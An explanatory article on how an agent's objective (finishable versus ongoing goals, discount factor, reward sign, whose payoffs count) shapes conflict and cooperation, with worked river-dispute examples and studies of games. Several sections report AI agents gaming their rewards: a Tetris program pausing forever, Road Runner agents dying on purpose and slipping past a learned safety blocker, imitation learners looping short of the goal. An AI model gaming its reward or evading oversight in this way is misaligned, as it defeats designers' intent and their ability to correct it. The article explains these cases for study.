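# How the choice of objective shapes what agents do in conflict and cooperation

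## What is an agent's objective, and what can be varied in it?

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its situation and acts on it, such as a person, a government or a computer program. Its objective is the quantity or condition that ranks its possible courses of action. Two agents with the same knowledge and options can act in opposite ways if their objectives rank those options differently. Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, defines objectives precisely. So does reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical scores.

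Suppose two districts draw water from the same river and disagree over their shares, and an agent has the task of ending the dispute. It could do this through a treaty that both districts accept, a threat that makes the weaker district drop its claim, or a settlement that promises more water than the river carries in a dry year. In each case, the agent's task is complete once the dispute ends.

Another agent's task is to keep the river basin productive. The quarrel matters to this agent only so far as it damages the basin. The agent might leave the question of water rights open for decades and renegotiate the shares every spring. It would rank the settlement that promises too much water near the bottom, whether or not the parties had signed it.

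### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. "Draw the agreed share in a wet year and ask for talks in a dry one" is a policy. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number for that step. The return is the total over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight when γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% when γ = 0.5. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no last step. A reward of 3 at every step forever adds up to 3/(1 − γ), which is 30 when γ = 0.9 and 6 when γ = 0.5.

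Suppose a district can pump a river dry this season for a reward of 10 and get nothing afterwards, or draw a sustainable 3 every season. For an agent with discount factor γ, the sustainable option is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. That is 30 for an agent with γ = 0.9, which holds back, and 6 for an agent with γ = 0.5, which pumps the river dry. The river is the same for both agents, and the preference switches at γ = 0.7.

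Small details of the reward can matter just as much. If a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting, a slow escape scores the same as a quick one, so the robot has no reason to hurry. If it instead gets −1 for every step inside the maze, quicker escapes score higher. Reinforcement learning uses the working assumption, called the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. The designer must still work out how to combine several aims, or several people's interests, into that one number.

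When more than one agent acts, the problem becomes a game, which consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. If the situation also changes from step to step, the model is a Markov game, which *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes as the many-agent version of the standard single-agent model. Each agent's return depends on what the others do, so an agent has to assume something about the others' policies to rank its own.

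An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. There can be more than one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, one preferring the opera and the other football. Going to the opera together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the football together, so knowing each person's objective is not enough to predict where they will go.

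Game theory and reinforcement learning developed separately, so they often use different terms for the same idea. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) matches these terms one by one. For instance, a game theorist's best response is the same operation as a reinforcement learner's greedy policy improvement. He also identifies where the translation fails. A learning agent can treat the other agents as part of its environment only while their policies stay fixed. If they are learning too, the environment changes as they learn, and methods that are sound for one agent are no longer justified.

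### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game of this kind has two agents and two actions. In the river example, an agent cooperates by drawing the agreed share and defects by drawing more. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other district cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other district defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so in a single round the agent can choose it without predicting what the other district will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates. The same reasoning holds for the other district, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

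Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium. A district that switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either district could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if they all do.

The particular numbers are a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the single-round argument requires only that exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats being exploited. For repeated play, theorists often add that mutual cooperation must give each player at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since taking turns averages 2.5 a round.

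The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the Rand Corporation, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess, for an audience of psychologists.

The payoffs measure how well each outcome meets an agent's objective, whatever it is, so the argument does not require agents to be selfish in the everyday sense. According to the encyclopedia's entry, members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may each do worse by those goals than if they had not pursued them rationally. If the numbers in the table counted orphans fed, and each delegate were responsible for the orphans in their own district, defection would still dominate. Because the payoffs already reflect the objectives, changing an agent's objective changes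 the numbers, and defection may then no longer dominate.

Real disputes seldom come down to a choice between two labelled actions. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes a game called Gathering, in which two learning agents collect apples for reward and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. Firing the beam earns no reward. The agents learned to coexist when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire as apples grew scarce. Agents capable of more complex strategies fired more often at every level of scarcity. In another game, Wolfpack, where success requires close coordination, agents with this extra capacity cooperated more.

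The Gathering agents became aggressive even though their reward stayed the same and included nothing for aggression. An objective's effect on behaviour depends on the environment and the agent's abilities, so a comparison of objectives has to hold both fixed.

### Five things a designer can vary

The two river agents differ most visibly in whether their goals can be finished. An achievement goal is satisfied once a stated condition is reached, such as "the dispute is over". A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true for as long as the system runs, such as "the basin stays productive". *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) writes the pair in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. For a condition φ, the achievement goal is ◇φ, "eventually φ", and the maintenance goal is □φ, "always φ". Once φ has been true, ◇φ is satisfied even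 if φ later becomes false, whereas □φ is violated if φ is false even once, however long it was true before.

Taken strictly, "always" means that a single drought would count as final failure. Agent programmers often use a reactive version instead, in which the agent must eventually restore φ whenever it fails. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a robot that heads for fuel when its tank falls below a threshold. Under a proactive maintenance goal, the robot would avoid situations that run the tank down. On the river, the reactive agent restricts pumping after the flow has dropped, while the proactive one issues fewer licences in wet years.

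According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), an agent drops an achievement goal once it succeeds but keeps a maintenance goal. One agent can hold both types. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats them as complementary, with the agent continuously enforcing some goals while transient ones guide it toward a specific target and drive its daily activity. For example, getting this spring's water shares signed can be a transient goal that helps keep a basin productive.

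In *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986), the philosopher James P. Carse informally distinguished games people play to win from games they play to keep playing. This distinction loosely resembles the one between achievement and maintenance goals, but the book is about human life and contains no theory of decision.

An objective's time horizon is separate from whether the goal is to achieve something or to maintain it. An agent can work for thirty years toward one treaty, which is an achievement goal with a long horizon, or try to keep the peace until the next election, which is a maintenance goal with a short one. Designers set the horizon through the discount factor, γ, or through a known last round. In comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report, John Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that might end after any round, and he saw that a fixed chance of ending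 works like discounting. If the interaction has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, an agent that otherwise weighs all rounds equally should act as if γ were 0.9.

A designer also decides whose outcomes count. One simple objective is the agent's own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by a weight w. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, like a delegate paid to represent one district. At w = 1 it counts both districts equally, as a mediator should. At w = −1 only its lead over the other district counts, so it will accept a loss for both if the other loses more.

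Most real tasks have more than one aim, and somebody has to choose how to combine them. The basin agent, for example, may care about both crops and fish. Scalarisation combines the scores on each aim into one number so that policies can be ranked, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking. Suppose one plan scores 10 on crops and 3 on fish, and another scores 6 on each. Adding the scores ranks the first plan higher, 13 to 12, but judging each plan by its lower score ranks the second higher, 6 to 3. The same arithmetic applies when the two scores belong to two districts, and theorists then call the formula a welfare function.

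Last, an objective may always favour more of something, or it may only require staying within a target range. A thermostat, for example, accepts any temperature within its range. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) does not count open-ended improvement, such as increasing reward, as a goal in the narrow sense, because it has no definite point of achievement. An agent that maximises the harvest always has some reason to take more water, while one that needs the harvest to stay between two levels has no such reason once it is there. But even with a target range, an agent that maximises the expected number of seasons spent inside it can still gain by making that outcome slightly more likely, and doing so may greatly harm something the designer forgot to mention.

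Ordinary instructions tend to change several of these settings at once. "End the dispute" and "keep the basin productive" differ in whether the goal can be finished, probably in time horizon, and perhaps in whose outcomes count. If agents given these two instructions act differently, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible. Experiments can have the same problem. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports, from only a few runs, that language models in a simulated crisis turned to nuclear weapons once one side had the explicit objective of resolving a border dispute on its own terms. That instruction sets a goal that can be finished and also favours one side's outcome.

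### Three senses of "objective"

People use the word "objective" for what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the agent pursues in practice. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and illustrate them with a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is to move the mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is reflected in what the robot actually does, and may match neither of the other two.

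In the river example, the designer may want lasting peace but write down "obtain a signed agreement by December". The signature is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. An agent that pressures the weaker district until it signs has fully met the written objective. The same thing happens without machines. Rudner and Toner give the familiar case of an organisation that wants its employees to understand a topic and requires a yearly training session, which the employees attend but mostly ignore.

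The written objective can be a reward function or a prompt. A reward function assigns a number to every outcome it covers and shapes the policy during training. A prompt is a text instruction to a language model that has already been trained. It assigns no numbers to outcomes and usually leaves most of them unranked. For example, "Resolve the dispute" leaves open how many broken dams a resolution is worth. How a model handles what the prompt leaves open depends on its earlier training, so two models may act differently on the same prompt.

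Distinguishing these senses of "objective" helps when something goes wrong. If the designer wrote down the wrong objective, a more faithful agent will only carry out the mistake more thoroughly. Better wording may not help if the written objective is right but the agent acts on a different one. Rudner and Toner point out that even an agent that does exactly what its designer wants can produce a bad result, because the designer may have malicious intentions.

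The objective an agent's behaviour pursues is also harder to establish than the other two. A designer can state a wish, and anyone can read a prompt or a reward function, but the objective behind a run of actions has to be inferred, and usually several fit. Suppose an agent brokers a water agreement in a wet year. An agent trying to end the dispute would have done that, and so would one trying to keep the basin productive. An observer can tell which it is in the first bad drought, when the agreement is still in force but the river can no longer supply the agreed amount of water.

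## Why does a goal that can be finished lead to different actions from one that cannot?

An agent that wants to end the river dispute differs from one that wants to keep the basin productive in how much it values speed and how much it cares about damage that outlasts the dispute.

### Reaching a condition and keeping it

Computer scientists call "eventually φ" a reachability goal and "always φ" an invariance goal, where φ is some condition. The goal "eventually signed" is met once the districts sign, and failed meetings never rule it out because the districts could still sign later. No run of good seasons is long enough to achieve "always productive", since a single barren season afterwards would violate it.

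Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) give general definitions of safety and liveness specifications in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. Loosely, a safety specification requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after a finite time, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness specification requires, again loosely, that something good eventually happens, and any finite history can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

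The two kinds of goal are also vulnerable in different ways. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) models a helpful and a hostile player who take turns controlling how uncertain events turn out. If the hostile player can break an "always" goal at all, it needs only one turn to do so, because the goal requires a condition to hold forever. The helpful player likewise needs only one turn to achieve a reachability goal, as long as the goal is still within reach. In a peace process, the parties may need only one good day to sign an agreement, but a single bad day may be enough to end the peace that follows.

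*General agents contain world models* (2025) builds tasks as sequences of sub-goals that the agent must satisfy in order. An earlier sub-goal doesn't have to stay satisfied after the agent moves on to the next. An agent could complete "reach a ceasefire, then hold elections" even if fighting resumed in between.

A goal of ending the dispute "eventually" does not reward speed, and neither does the maze robot's undiscounted reward for escaping. To rank two methods that are both certain to end the dispute, the designer has to add a criterion, such as a deadline or an instruction to finish in the fewest expected steps.

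### Force or talks

Suppose a system yields nothing while a dispute lasts, and an agent has two ways to try to end it. Force succeeds with probability 0.9 at each step but leaves a damaged system that yields 2 per step forever. Talks succeed with probability 0.1 at each step and leave a healthy system that yields 10 per step forever.

An event with probability p at each step takes 1/p steps to happen, on average. Force therefore takes an average of 1.1 steps and talks take 10, so an agent that minimises the time to the end uses force. An agent with a deadline of five steps also uses force, because force meets the deadline 99.999% of the time and talks only 41% of the time. Neither calculation uses the yields of 2 and 10.

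Another agent maximises the discounted yield of the system, with no end point. Call its expected return V while the dispute is still open, and let h be the yield per step afterwards. A settled system is worth h/(1 − γ). One step from now, the agent has that settled system with probability p, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started:

V = γ[p × h/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)V]

Solving for V gives:

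V = γph / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))]

At γ = 0.9, force is worth 17.8 and talks are worth 47.4, so this agent talks.

| | Force | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps to the end | 1.1 | 10 |
| Chance of ending within 5 steps | 99.999% | 41% |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 17.8 | 47.4 |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 |

The choice flips where the two returns are equal, at γ = 0.8/1.52, or about 0.53. Below that, even an agent with no end point uses force, because most of the healthy years are too far off to count for much. An impatient agent with an endless goal can thus behave just like one that wants the dispute over quickly. (Nobody in this example responds to the agent's patience, as other players would in a repeated game.)

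A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best choice at every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which any policy optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal, and proves that every finite problem has one. Here this factor is the flip point of 0.53, and talks are the Blackwell-optimal choice.

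The flip point depends heavily on how much damage force does. If force left a system worth 6 per step instead of 2, the flip point would rise to 0.92, and the agent with γ = 0.9 would use force, because using it would be worth 53.4 and not using it 47.4. If force did no damage, both agents would use it at any discount factor below 1.

A finishable goal doesn't have to favour force. If the designer changes the goal from "the dispute is over" to "the dispute is over and the system is healthy", the agent talks, because force does permanent damage and so can't achieve the new goal. The original goal led to force because it left out the state of the system after the dispute. But the designer has to know beforehand what to include in the goal, whereas an agent that maximises yield takes into account any later loss that lowers the yield.

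### Average reward and lasting damage

Designers can avoid choosing a discount factor by using the average reward, which is the mean reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. Kazemi and colleagues argue that this suits tasks with no natural end. Discounting favours short-term gains, and setting the discount factor γ very close to 1 to compensate makes learning slow and sometimes unstable. In the dispute, talks average 10 per step and force averages 2, so an agent that maximises the average reward chooses talks.

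However, the average ignores how long the dispute lasts. Suppose slow talks succeed with probability 0.001 per step, and so take 1,000 steps on average. Their long-run average is still 10, so they rank equal with ordinary talks. A discounting agent would prefer force to these slow talks unless its γ were above about 0.996. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy with the best average need not be Blackwell optimal, and that Blackwell-optimal policies also limit, to some degree, the costs incurred on the way to that average. A Blackwell-optimal agent would pick ordinary talks over slow ones.

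If damage heals, the long-run average is also the same for force and talks. Suppose the damaged system has a fixed chance of full recovery at each step. Both methods then average 10, and a very patient agent compares their total losses relative to a system that was healthy from the start. Talks lose 10 per step for 10 steps, or 100 in all. Force loses about 11 during the dispute and then 8 per step until the system recovers. If recovery takes 20 steps on average, force loses 171 and the agent talks. If recovery takes less than about 11 steps on average, the agent uses force, however patient it is.

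Permanent damage also makes the problem harder to learn. As Kazemi and colleagues explain, average-reward methods are typically guaranteed to succeed only if the agent can get from every state to every other state, and here it cannot get from the damaged system to the healthy one. An agent that learns by trial and error over a single lifetime might find out that force ruins the system only by ruining it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the point more generally in *Trial without Error*: without prior knowledge, an agent that learns without a model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar.

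### Penalties and bonuses for each step

Designers can also create this difference by accident, through the sign of the reward. Learning programs commonly assign zero reward to everything after the end of a task. An agent that gets a negative reward at every step therefore gains by ending the task in any way it can, while one that gets a positive reward at every step loses reward by ending it.

Suppose a mediator with discount factor γ = 0.9 has a mission that ends when the parties settle. If the mediator gets a reward of −1 for each day of the dispute, force is worth −1.1, talks are worth −5.3 and never settling is worth −10. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for each quiet day of the mission, talks that stay quiet until they succeed are worth 5.3, but keeping things quiet without ever settling is worth 10, so the mediator has a reason never to settle the dispute.

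The problem arises because the mediator's pay stops at the settlement. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every step's reward raises every policy's return equally, so their ranking doesn't change. If the pay continued through every quiet day after a settlement, the mediator would no longer lose by settling, and if the pay were higher on those days, it would gain. A one-off bonus could also work, but it would have to exceed all the pay the mediator gives up. For a mediator that could settle this morning, that is 10 days' pay at γ = 0.9 and 100 days' pay at γ = 0.99.

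*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this problem in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner gets a higher reward for steps with a higher D. Researchers had been calculating that reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log(D), which is never positive.

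In the simplest example, an expert walks from one square to a second and from there to the goal. The learner can also step back from the second square to the first and repeat part of the route. With the positive formula, the two forward steps earn about 0.3 and 0.48, and the step back earns roughly nothing. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal returns about 0.77 and taking one detour first returns about 1.06, so the learner scores higher with the detour even though the discriminator correctly marks the backward step as unlike the expert.

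Kostrikov and colleagues then tested the effect of the reward's sign alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls into a bad position. They fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so the robot received a constant positive reward and learned nothing from any expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright longer earned it more reward. On a task where a simulated arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

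Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two effects survival bias and termination bias. They calculate that in an idealised case, where each expert move earns a fixed reward and every other move earns nothing, an agent earns more by looping just short of the goal than by finishing whenever the discount factor γ is at least 0.618. They also trained agents in small grid worlds. One was an empty room that the agent could leave only by reaching the goal. Another had four doors, any of which ended the episode, although only the red one counted as success. In a third, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed.

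| Reward per step | Empty room | Four doors | Red door, then blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, negative | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Learned, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, always negative | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| Learned, either sign | 100% | 97% | 91% |

These success rates come from 20 trials in each of three training runs, so small differences mean little. The constant penalty is the most informative row, because the penalty contains no information about the task. The agent trained with it always succeeded in the empty room, where the only way out was the right one. With four doors, it went to the nearest, whatever the colour. Its success rate there is 25% in the paper's text, which is what chance would give, but 38% in the paper's table. In the third world it never completed the task.

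A larger penalty would not help. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that where an episode can end in several ways, too heavy a penalty may push the agent towards the shortest exit instead of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues instead learned a reward for the state after the end, so that ending was no longer worth zero by default. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to copy the human demonstrations. An adapted version succeeded only 26% of the time in Jena and colleagues' four-door world, and they suggest that it failed to distinguish one kind of ending from another. Their own reward formula can be positive or negative at each step, which penalises looping and rewards following the expert.

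### A paused game and a deliberate death

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that played old Nintendo games. It recorded a person playing, found values in the game's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would raise them further. In Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks into complete rows, it stacked the blocks badly and completed no rows. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

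Murphy's program also paused another game, Bubble Bobble, for about a thousand frames until its random search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris it had no good continuation to find. The likely reason for the pausing, according to Murphy, is that some values in memory, such as the position in the background music, keep rising during a pause, so a paused game probably counts as modest progress. The program searched ahead and did not learn from rewards, but the incentive is much like that of the mediator who keeps things quiet and never settles the dispute.

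In the Atari game Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird. Saunders and colleagues describe agents that learned to die on purpose in this game, a habit that earlier researchers had already reported. The agents did this to earn more points rather than to end the run, which continues after a death while lives remain. An agent that died at the right moment repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The objective only partly explains this behavior, since a player who had mastered the second level would have had no such reason to die.

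Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked any move about to kill it on the first level, and a second program learned to imitate those decisions. After 16 million frames, the agent got around the program by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The program presumably failed to recognise this position as dangerous. The researchers corrected errors in the training examples and retrained the program, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The deaths never stopped completely, and the agent still had the same reason to die.

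### The case for goals that can be finished

An agent with a finishable goal can stop once it reaches that goal. People can check whether it has succeeded, and it has no reason to prolong the task unless something else rewards it for doing so. A definite end point also gives the agent something to commit to, which can help when success depends on several agents acting together.

Game theorists study this problem with the stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone or join a hunt for a stag, which fails without enough hunters. For two hunters, with a hare worth 1 and a share of the stag worth 5, the payoffs are:

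| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Agent hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates. The risk is hunting stag alone. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. An agent should hunt stag if it thinks the probability that the other will too is above 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected payoff from stag (5 × 0.2) equals the payoff of 1 from hare. The agent needs more confidence in each partner when the hunt needs more people. If a stag takes four hunters and the agent has exactly three possible partners, who decide independently, each must be at least 58% likely to come. If it takes seven hunters and there are six possible partners, the figure is 76%.

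Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested whether commitment helps. Their "willed" agents pick a target and keep reducing their distance to it, even if the trade-offs change along the way. Their "rational" agents maximise expected reward. At every step, a rational agent uses the others' movements to infer what they are hunting, simulates 15 possible futures and chooses its target again.

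The agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with three stags and twenty hares. Each agent could catch one animal per episode. A hare was worth 1 to whoever caught it, and a stag was worth 5 to each member of the smallest group able to catch it. The researchers varied the size of that group and the number of agents committed to hunting stag.

When catching a stag required only two hunters, adding committed agents lowered the group's payoff, because the rational agents already coordinated well and the committed ones were too rigid. With three or four hunters required, adding a few committed agents raised the payoff, but adding too many lowered it. The gains were largest at five or six, where each additional committed agent raised the payoff. At seven or more, small numbers of committed agents made no difference, but a large enough group raised the payoff.

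In a further experiment, the agents chose their own targets, and catching a stag took four hunters. One group planned only once, at the start, while another replanned at every step. When a share of a stag was worth 50, the group that planned once had a higher normalised payoff than the group that replanned (0.782 against 0.716). When a share was worth 10, its payoff was lower (0.510 against 0.607). Each figure is an average over 300 episodes.

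Huang and colleagues suggest that constant replanning makes agents overreact to noise and abandon joint hunts too early, and that commitment makes an agent predictable to its partners. At the higher reward, however, replanning less often did not bring the gradual improvement we might expect from this explanation. Groups that replanned for half or a fifth of the steps scored between 0.68 and 0.70, slightly below groups that replanned constantly. The benefit may therefore be limited to full commitment and high stakes. The comparison also depends on how well the rational agents planned, and 15 simulated futures is a modest number.

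The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a definite target can sometimes do better if it stops recalculating. It did not compare finishable goals with endless ones, since every agent was after a single catch. Even when stopping helps, the benefit may go to others, because at most group sizes the most strongly committed agents earned less than the least committed ones.

Commitment works in the stag hunt because, once enough hunters have committed, the others gain by joining them. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting however many others cooperate. In Huang and colleagues' mathematical analysis of that game, the rational agents all defect and exploit the committed cooperators, who keep cooperating.

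## Does caring about the future make agents more peaceful?

An agent that will meet the same partner again has a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because the partner may stop cooperating if the agent defects today. This reason gets stronger as the agent gives more weight to later rounds. But patience also raises the value of a war that settles a dispute for good, and a patient agent may start one if it expects to be weaker later. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the other side can still retaliate after an attack and whether it will keep its promises.

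### Cooperation backed by retaliation

Suppose the two river districts play the prisoner's dilemma every season, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both districts follow a policy of permanent retaliation, which means they cooperate until either one defects, then defect forever.

A district that always cooperates gets 3 every season, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). One that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later season, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

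3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At γ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14. At γ = 0.4, cooperating yields 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection. The threat is believable because once each district expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone.

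Milder retaliation sustains cooperation only if the districts are more patient. A district playing tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move. Defecting once against it and then cooperating yields 5 and then 0 over two seasons instead of 3 and 3, which is unprofitable only if γ is at least 2/3. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at a lower γ, but a single mistake ends it for good.

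The general result is called the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough and can see what the others have done, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than it could guarantee itself if all the others played against it.

Patient agents can also sustain unfair patterns. Suppose the first district overdraws every second season while the second always keeps to its share, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent retaliation. The first district averages 4 a season and the second 1.5. At γ = 0.9, the second district still does better by accepting this than by rebelling, because retaliation would then leave it with 1 a season. Endless mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

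### A known last round

Suppose both districts know that the tenth season is the last. Neither can retaliate afterward, so both defect in that season. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the ninth season affects the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. By the same reasoning, they defect in every earlier season, however much they value the future. A fishery with a known final season or a crisis with a deadline creates a similar incentive to defect near the end.

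*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether people respond to the possibility of further rounds or only to the length of a game. Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner in each game. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew that a game would last exactly two or exactly four rounds, which are also the average lengths of the random games.

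The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each type, while they were still learning.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| Random end, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random end, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

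In single-round games, 9% to 10% of students cooperated. The clearest evidence that the future affects cooperation comes from the fourth round. Both groups had played for equally long, but 35% cooperated when the game might continue and 11% when they knew it would not, close to the single-round rate. In an additional experiment, 93% of subjects guessed the average length of the random games correctly or too low, so the students had not simply overestimated how long these games would last.

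The prediction that cooperation unravels from the last round was less accurate. It implies no cooperation in games of fixed length, but a third of the students cooperated at the start of the four-round games. Early cooperation can make sense, even when the last round is known, for a player who thinks the partner might be committed to retaliating. With experience, though, the students moved closer to the prediction. Over all rounds, cooperation in the four-round games fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth, while in the longer random games it began at 40% and ended at 46%.

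Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs whose thresholds lie on either side of 1/2. In the first set, players earned 65 points for mutual cooperation, 100 for exploiting a cooperator and 35 for mutual defection, so the formula above gives a threshold of 35/65, or 0.54. In the second, the payoffs were 75, 100 and 45, which gives a threshold of 25/55, or 0.45. When the game continued with probability 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second.

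The threshold therefore predicted where cooperation would be rare much better than where it would be common. Even at 19%, the pairs that could have sustained cooperation mostly failed to do so. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave their subjects far more practice, with between 23 and 77 repeated games each. Cooperation declined to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium, and experienced players often failed to reach it even where it could. The working-paper version of the study casts doubt on the common assumption that people will cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium.

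### Retaliation, reputation and contracts among language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *CoopEval* on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players contribute to a shared fund. In single-round games, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time.

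The researchers then changed the games in ways that make cooperation an equilibrium. Under repetition, the same models met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each model met a new partner every round and could see that partner's recent record and, in one version, also the records of earlier partners. Under mediation, each model could let a mediator decide for it, and everyone knew the mediator's plan. Under contracts, the models agreed on payments to each other that depended on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

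The scores below are averages across all four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

| | All six models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
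| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for high payoffs removed the little cooperation in the single-round games but made cooperation almost universal when the games were repeated. This fits the folk theorem, since the models were still pursuing only their own points. Each combination of models and games ran just three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

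Reputation worked less well than hoped, although in theory it can also support cooperation. In games with reputation, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. An agent that responds this way gives others little reason to build a good record, however patient they are.

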